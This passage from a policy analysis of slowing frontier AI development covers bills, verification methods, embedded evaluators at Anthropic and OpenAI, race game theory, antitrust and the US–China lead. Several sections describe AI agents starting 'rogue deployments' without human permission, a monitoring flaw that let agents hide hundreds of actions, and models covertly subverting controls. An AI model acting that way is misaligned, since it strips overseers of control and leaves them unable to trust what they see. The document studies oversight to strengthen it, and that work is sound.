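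The fifth principle is the closest to a conditional rule on pace. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei considers two versions. The law could limit the compute companies spend on improving capabilities, or it could block the training or deployment of models that reach set capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers the second and would let an agency set the levels.

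Amodei's second principle, on testing, would already let the government block a release, training run or internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. To block a model under this principle, the government would presumably have to show that the model was too dangerous. The fifth principle could shift the burden of proof by requiring any developer that reached a fixed level of capability to show that its safeguards were good enough. That would help when test results are inconclusive, which currently tends to favour release.

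This goes further than an earlier Anthropic paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which said the government should be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Adding training and internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it, as the summer's incidents showed.

Amodei has not proposed any capability levels or said which safeguards would match them, so the fifth principle is still an outline. It would also depend on the agency's staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, comments on a different plan under which the US testing centre CAISI would check models before release. It warns that such a check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, and that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with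 only about five frontier companies, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think the plan would make matters worse. They argue that regulators don't know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, and that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. That risk is serious if an approval counts as evidence that a model is safe, but smaller if companies remain liable for harm after approval, as Amodei proposes. He would also let states adopt stricter rules, making federal law "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

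Others doubt that Anthropic will push for such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists publicly promised to revise the draft after it leaked. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes to test whether Anthropic supports it.

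OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It would also require a company to show adequate protections before moving to a higher level of capability. However, it does not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and without an enforcer the requirement would be another voluntary commitment.

### The Sanders and Casar bill, and the administration's opposition

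Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

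The pause is a uniform rule, since good test results would not exempt any developer. The later approvals would be conditional. The permanent ban depends on capability but, unlike Amodei's fifth principle, makes no exception for safeguards. Someone who doubts that people can control superintelligence would see this as an advantage, because no company could use a persuasive safety case to get past the threshold.

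The definition of superintelligence would therefore matter a great deal, and the sponsors' own materials define it differently. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Some existing models arguably meet the summary's broader definition, so a ban meant for future systems could also cover current products. Both documents also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, for which there is no agreed test.

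Republicans control the current Congress, and the bill will expire in January 2027 unless it passes first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where the balance of power will be different. They would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

Trump has shown little interest in signing such a law. In September he told the UN General Assembly that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Los Angeles Times notes that he has also resisted industry leaders' calls for greater government oversight. He signed the Accord a week after the speech, so he accepts voluntary audits, but a law that let officials stop a training run would go much further.

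### Can a US agency order a slowdown now?

US federal agencies probably could not order a general halt to frontier AI development under existing law. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and that no existing statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs, the allocation of compute or caps on capability. An agency could try to stretch an older law, but since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Halting frontier AI development would almost certainly be such a decision.

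A president who wanted to slow AI development would have partial powers to do so. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report large training runs. The same law has allowed presidents to direct materials and services to national defence, and a future government might claim that this includes computing power. But Congress designed the law to get things produced, and using it to stop production would invite a lawsuit. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war.

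Other laws affect AI companies without directly controlling how fast they train models. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of chips and model weights, which limits foreign access but not domestic training. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it might pursue a company that publicly promised to delay a dangerous model and then secretly released it. Such a case would take a long time and would depend on the company having made that promise. Companies could also agree to slow down together, but this raises antitrust questions.

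Officials can still influence AI companies without clear legal authority. In the summer of 2026, they made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and intervened over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. A company that wants government contracts and good relations with the White House has reasons to cooperate. The formal process for sharing models with the government before release, which Trump created by executive order in June, is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

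This kind of pressure can work quickly in an emergency, but it is a poor substitute for a conditional rule. Officials do not have to publish a threshold or treat companies with the same test results alike, and a company has no clear way to show that it has done enough to continue. Pressure also works best on releases, which officials can anticipate. The federal government would very likely need a new law to stop a dangerous training run if the developer wanted to continue.

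## Checking that developers comply

A law that limited training would still depend on facts that the developer knows best. Someone outside the company has to verify that it tested the right model, ran the tests properly, reported the results, and slowed down when the law required it. A company could cheat at any of these points by submitting an older version of the model, giving the model a small token budget during testing, leaving a bad result out of its report, or announcing a pause while another team kept training.

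If a developer files a hash of its model's weights, as annawang suggests for waiting periods, an auditor can check that the tested model and the model in use are identical. But a hash cannot show whether the developer has a stronger model that it never submitted. Outsiders therefore need several ways of checking, especially for models that the public never sees.

| Means of checking | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Use for unreleased models |
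|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk reports | Weak arguments, missing tests | Evidence the company left out | Only what the company describes |
| Outside tests | What the supplied model can and will do | Stronger models, and how staff use them | Good, if the company supplies them |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal incidents and broken promises | Whatever they have no time or permission to read | Good |
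| Compute accounting | Unreported training, breaches of a compute limit | Whether a model is dangerous | Good, since all training uses compute |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Problems that staff haven't noticed | Good, but unpredictable |
| Hardware-based checks | False records of what chips did | Chips outside the system | Potentially good, but still in development |

### Reports and outside tests

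In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, thezvi values risk reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the company. But he doesn't know how anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

An honest report at least lets outsiders find weak arguments. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about research automation mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out. METR could criticise this only because Anthropic disclosed it, and a vaguer report would have given reviewers less to object to.

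Outside testers can check for themselves what a model can do, but they depend on the company for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that testers often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

Until recently, testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testing the model alone cannot reveal, such as whether monitors cover every internal use and what staff do after an alert.

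### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried to assess whole companies in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR considered what the agents could do, whether they might try to start such a deployment, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

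METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If nine months pass between assessments and the time horizon METR measures for AI models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the second assessment will cover models with nearly six times the time horizon of those in the first. Assessments this far apart can show a trend but would come too late to inform many decisions about individual models.

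Companies could not veto METR's public report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but METR says the pilot was not designed for robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

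METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Its concessions to them probably helped to get all four to take part, and the assessments produced evidence that nobody outside had seen before. But the same terms would not work for a binding rule, because a company with a bad result could leave. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR still considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of single models at release. A regulator could keep the periodic format but not allow companies to withdraw silently.

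### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

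The six METR staff on the team cannot see customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers or, in general, model architecture. Anthropic may share architectural details when they are essential to a risk assessment. The team must also keep its work secret from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a middle tier that can publish without approval but gets less information, and a lower tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, that needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

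These are strong rights by industry standards, and Anthropic did not initially offer them to everyone. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

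Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people would use most of their capacity just to keep up with internal documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

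Funding is less of a problem for METR than for some other evaluators, because METR takes no money from AI companies (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*). Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. A team within Accenture that depends on one client's money might not survive losing that client, even though the firm as a whole is large enough to.

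### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | Six people for the whole company |
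| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Staff contacts that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second study is not settled |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
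| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after pretraining | No publication of results on internal-only models |

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will study training, evaluations and internal deployment, and ask whether any reasoning about subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

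Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six weeks on site, and it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The restriction on disclosing findings about internal-only models matters most for a rule about pace, because Transluce could find a serious fault in an unreleased model and be unable to tell the public. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so some people with authority over the company could still learn of the fault.

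Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what staff tell each other. OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but sees a larger gap in that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Under a conditional rule, an evaluator's main task is to establish whether the developer complies.

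By early December, Apollo was publicly disputing its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the transcripts, the monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. A rule should specify in advance what happens after such a report, because a company that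 may proceed whenever evaluators are uncertain has a reason to keep them uncertain.

Evaluators with even limited access to a developer can find problems that no outside test would. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

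### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may know about a secret training run or a suppressed result long before an evaluator asks about it. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify a compute limit if the penalties for cheating were harsh. A large hidden run needs many people's cooperation. If 20 people knew about one and each had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 88 percent. If fear of dismissal lowered each person's chance to 2 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 33 percent.

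In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

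According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Outsiders have not seen the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, so they can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The researchers might have broken a confidentiality rule while giving METR information that it needed. But colleagues who don't know what they are allowed to share may decide to say less to evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended. A law could reduce this problem by protecting anything an employee tells an approved evaluator, who would then be responsible for keeping trade secrets out of public reports.

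Lawsuits are another way to obtain internal records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state can demand documents that OpenAI never offered its evaluators, though probably too late to affect any decision about the models involved.

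### Counting compute

A rule about how a company divides its compute, such as a minimum share for outside customers, is easier to audit than a judgement about danger. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and must use 70 percent of those hours (50.4 million) to serve customers. If the work it billed to customers would need only 43 million, auditors have to find out what happened to the other 7.4 million. They also have to check that the customers are real and that the company isn't training on data it generated for them.

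The AI Futures Project would have auditors with extensive internal access check compliance, helped by AI systems. An AI auditor could examine confidential records, and the company could then wipe the auditor's memory. To enforce a rule about which models may do AI research, auditors would also have to classify what each model was working on. This is harder than counting chip-hours, because the same coding agent might fix a customer's billing system and improve a training method on the same day.

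Hardware and cryptography could reduce the need to trust the company's records. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about which program it is running. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation followed a rule without revealing the model or the data. Network taps would let auditors measure the traffic between chips directly. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within the United States, but wants these tools as extra protection and would rely on them more heavily in an international agreement.

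None of these tools would detect "dark compute", or undeclared chips. They also cannot show that a model is safe, because a company could stay within its compute limit and still give a deceptive model control of its research.

### Capture and selective enforcement

Companies and governments can manipulate a risk judgement more easily than a compute limit, mainly because bias in a judgement is hard to prove. A company could bribe officials to ignore a breach of a compute limit, but the records would still show the breach. If an assessor puts a company's risk at 0.8 percent a month, just under a 1 percent ceiling, nobody can prove that an honest assessor would have said 1.2 percent.

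Compute limits are not completely neutral either. A rule that 70 percent of compute must serve customers would barely affect a company with many customers but would greatly restrict a research company with few, so a government could choose the percentage with a particular company in mind. But it would have to do this openly and apply the same percentage to companies it favors.

The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several assessors, using the same weights for every company. It lists company pressure and government malice as weaknesses of risk ceilings and does not offer averaging as a cure, but this method would make it harder to buy a favourable result or to change the weights against one company. A single hostile assessor could still make a company fail. If two of three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2 percent, the third can push the average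 over the 1 percent ceiling by claiming anything above 2.6 percent. An assessor who favours the company has less influence, because no estimate can go below zero. If the other two agree on a figure above 1.5 percent, the company fails whatever the third says. A median would protect against one dishonest assessor in either direction, but it would also ignore a lone assessor who had noticed a real danger.

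Neither method helps if all the assessors have the same reason to be lenient. They may all depend on the companies for access, as METR says it does, or hope for the same contracts. A levy on every frontier company could pay for the assessments, and a public body could assign the assessors. That would weaken the companies' influence but strengthen the government's, so the assessors would need fixed terms and some protection from dismissal.

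Publishing the reasoning behind decisions would let outsiders ask why two companies with similar evidence were treated differently. This works less well when the company can redact the evidence, as OpenAI can, so a court or an appeal panel should see the unredacted evidence. Evaluators should also be able to appeal, because appeals by companies alone would correct only decisions that were too strict.

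These protections would make a biased decision harder to reach and easier to expose, but they would not stop a government that controlled the assessors, the panel and the funding. That is a good reason to limit what any one judgement can do. For example, a single assessor who documents a serious danger could hold a model back for 30 days. The hold would then lapse unless a majority of the assessors confirmed it. A compute limit could also apply to every company, regardless of what the assessors decided.

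## Competitors and other countries

Even an honestly enforced rule binds only the developers it covers, and their rivals' reactions may cancel some or all of the safety gained.

### A race between two companies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A is careful and company B is careless. At full speed, A adds 2 percentage points to this year's chance of a catastrophe and B adds 6. Slowing down cuts A's contribution to 1 point and B's to 2. The market is worth 100. The companies get 50 each if they move at the same speed, but if only one slows down, it gets 30 and its rival gets 70. A catastrophe would cost each company 400, so a company's payoff is its share of the market minus 400 times the total chance of catastrophe.

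| | Chance of catastrophe | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 8% | 18 | 18 |
| Only A slows | 7% | 2 | 42 |
| Only B slows | 4% | 54 | 14 |
| Both slow | 3% | 38 | 38 |

In July, Axios described the AI industry's position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, so without a rule they all race, even though they would all prefer that everyone slowed down.

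A rule that binds only A lowers the risk from 8 to 7 percent if B carries on as before. But B now has more revenue and may spend it on going faster. If that raises B's contribution from 6 points to 7, the total returns to 8 percent and the rule has no net effect. If B's contribution rises to 9, the total becomes 10 percent, which is worse than having no rule. B might instead slow down because nobody is close behind it, which would lower the total further. Because A was adding so little risk, even a small reaction from B can outweigh the benefit of slowing A.

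A law that binds both companies cuts the risk to 3 percent and leaves each 20 better off. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law whose limits it would not adopt alone, though it might also ask for one to keep out newcomers.

If only B, the riskier company, has to slow, the risk falls to 4 percent. That is most of the benefit of slowing both, and A would have to add another 4 points of risk to cancel it. But B ends up with 14, less than it had without a rule, so it has a reason to dispute or hide its test results. B can also escape the limit by becoming safer. If it cut its full-speed contribution to 2 points of risk, it could race again and would earn 34. The improvement would be worth 20 to B under this rule, compared with 16 without it.

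Seeing each other's test results changes nothing in a single round if the results only confirm these numbers, but a surprising result could matter. If B learned that racing added 8 points of risk instead of 6, the added risk would outweigh the lost customers for B, and it would slow down without a rule.

Over many rounds, companies that share results can each slow down on condition that the other does too. A would gain 16 by cheating once, then lose 20 in every later round because both would go back to racing. Keeping the bargain is better for A if it values the next round at least 44 percent as much as the present one. If B sees A's results a round late, A can cheat twice before B reacts, and the figure rises to 67 percent. Frequent tests therefore make the bargain easier to sustain. The AI Futures Project expects that risk assessments that everyone trusts could allow companies to slow down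 step by step, but warns that a single defector could restart the race. The bargain also fails if one round of cheating would win the race for good.

Shared results can do harm if they reveal capabilities as well as dangers, because a company that learns it is only a month behind a competitor may speed up.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a way for one company's test result to slow its rivals too. It has five steps:

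1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays planned training runs, and does not deploy it. The developer treats similar models the same way, restricts access to any that are already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
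5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The news could reach rivals directly, through a public announcement, or through an auditor that works for several companies. Participation could be voluntary and rest on public pressure, or companies could sign an agreement. They could also hire the same auditor and promise to pause whenever any of its clients fails a test. In the strictest version, the law would require the tests and the pauses.

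One model's failed test triggers the scheme, but the response is much closer to a uniform rule, since a company whose own model passed may still have to stop. Companies therefore have less to lose by testing honestly, because one that finds a danger does not hand its rivals a lead. However, a company that is far behind loses little from a general pause, so it might report a doubtful failure to stop the leaders.

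Alaga and Schuett leave open how bad a result must be to trigger the response, and which models count as similar. They suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or compute. After the Hugging Face break-in, a narrow definition might have covered only OpenAI's models, while a broad one would have stopped every developer of capable coding agents. Alaga and Schuett want the trigger to be rare because the response is intrusive. The scheme also rules out publishing the weights of frontier models, since nobody can withdraw them after release.

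### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts automatically condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output, however good their motives. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Courts could easily see a pact to slow development as a limit on output. Companies that funded safety research together but set their own timetables would be in a much stronger legal position.

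Safety is a weak defence for such a pact. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Coordinated pausing is therefore most open to legal challenge when companies sign an agreement. Alaga and Schuett think that having a third party relay the test results could avoid some of the concerns. A law requiring each company to pause would avoid most of them, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

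In September 2026, Amodei called for coordination and said some forms of it would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill.

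Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful American companies would decide how fast everyone could develop AI.

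Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, considers existing law sufficient but has invited AI companies to bring him concrete concerns. The department is considering new guidance, possibly based on a 2014 statement that let companies share technical information about cyber threats. Similar guidance could cover jailbreaks, incidents and model flaws, but might not cover an agreement about release dates or the pace of training. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it.

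The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about the question in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that reduce competition. Guidance is also limited because it controls only what the agencies choose to prosecute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. On 18 September a group of AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that the companies cannot respond by restricting competition.

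Companies can therefore share most safety findings at fairly low legal risk, and each can slow down on its own. Agreeing to slow down together is legally riskier, but it does the most good in the two-company example. This is a strong argument for legislation, because a law binding both companies would achieve the same result without a private agreement.

### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

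A company that fears losing to a careless rival can also reserve the right to relax its own rules. METR's 2023 proposal and the 2025 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI all included such a clause, with different conditions:

| | When it applies | What the company may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal (2023) | Rivals' progress is dangerous enough, and the company has tried everything else | Continue development | Tell its employees, its board and the government that its own development is no longer safe |
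| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | A rival has crossed or will soon cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | OpenAI has confirmed that a rival's High or Critical system lacks comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards for that danger | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

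The two-company example supports such clauses, since binding only the careful company can raise the total risk. A company that stopped would also lose much of its influence over how the industry behaves. And a promise without exceptions may not last, because company leaders who come to believe that keeping it would do harm will probably rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. If an exception has conditions attached, outsiders at least know what the company owes them when it uses the exception.

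Critics can reply that a leading AI company almost always has a rival close behind, so the exception is likely to apply just when the promise becomes hard to keep. The company also decides whether the conditions hold. If every company adopted OpenAI's clause, safeguards could weaken step by step. Suppose the filters at three companies stop 95 percent of attacks and those at a fourth stop 50 percent. One of the three could point to the fourth and drop to 60 percent, and the other two could then point to both. All three might end up with filters only slightly better than the fourth company's. OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk meaningfully should prevent this, but each company could argue that its own change added little risk.

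METR's version is the hardest to abuse because no company wants to tell the government that its work is unsafe, especially when customers and investors are likely to hear of it. The admission would also give the government a reason to restrict the company's rivals. OpenAI's version limits how far safeguards may fall, which METR's does not. A good clause would require both the admission and the limit. Anthropic's current policy needs no such clause for its duty to delay, because that duty already depends on what its competitors do.

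### How far ahead the United States is

Governments face the same dilemma as companies, and most American arguments about it concern China. People quote very different figures for the US lead, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Public releases of leading Chinese and American models, on average | About 7 months |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese and American capabilities overall | 4 to 8 months |
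| AI Futures Project | How long China would need to catch up if the US halted | About 12 months |
| ChinaTalk | How far behind China would be if it could not follow American work | 13 to 14 months |

ChinaTalk estimates that Epoch's figure is about two months too low, because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

These figures don't show how soon people will be able to download a model as capable as today's best public one and remove its safeguards. That depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Axios reported in July that China's open-weight models were closing the gap.

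By the AI Futures Project's two figures, China would need 12 months to close a gap of 4 to 8 months, which means it would be moving at only a third to two-thirds of its usual speed. It would slow down because much of its progress depends on American work. One form of this dependence is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk prefers the wider term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The term also covers copying proven methods, buying training data after the price has fallen, and theft.

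### Would slowing down hand over the lead?

Let L be the American lead in months, s the pace of American progress after a slowdown, and c the pace of Chinese progress, with 1 as the normal pace for both. China catches up after

L / (c − s)

months. Suppose the lead is 6 months and the United States slows to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in a year. If it slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, it needs two years, and if it also falls to half speed, it never catches up. The whole dispute is about c.

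People who expect American companies to lose their lead in a slowdown think c would stay near 1. Chinese companies have capable researchers, can rent foreign computing power and have smuggled chips. The lead might also shrink faster than the formula implies if Chinese companies automated AI research while American ones slowed down.

ChinaTalk gives several reasons to expect a lower c. It cites IFP's estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about half of that. A 16-fold difference is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and American companies that gave up half their compute would lose only about that much of their lead. This assumes that the past relationship between compute and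 capability continues.

The effect also depends on which stage the rule slows. Limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the lead, though according to ChinaTalk they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Longer delays before release would barely slow work inside the companies and could preserve or even widen the lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

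American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences hold, slowing down would deny China less than these estimates assume, but the United States would also have a longer lead and so more room to slow down. The defences may not hold, however. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in access to Claude, and notes that hiding a model's reasoning does not hide the code it writes or the steps it takes. Chinese companies can test that code automatically and train on what works.

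Theft may be a bigger problem than distillation. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies cannot yet keep out state-backed thieves, so if the companies race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing capability development while improving security could give the United States a larger lead when it matters most.

These arguments support a short slowdown better than a long one. The AI Futures Project itself thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, and would have it speed up again if China were about to take the lead. These estimates are judgements, and a government relying on them would need good intelligence about Chinese progress and the ability to reverse the slowdown quickly.

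### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

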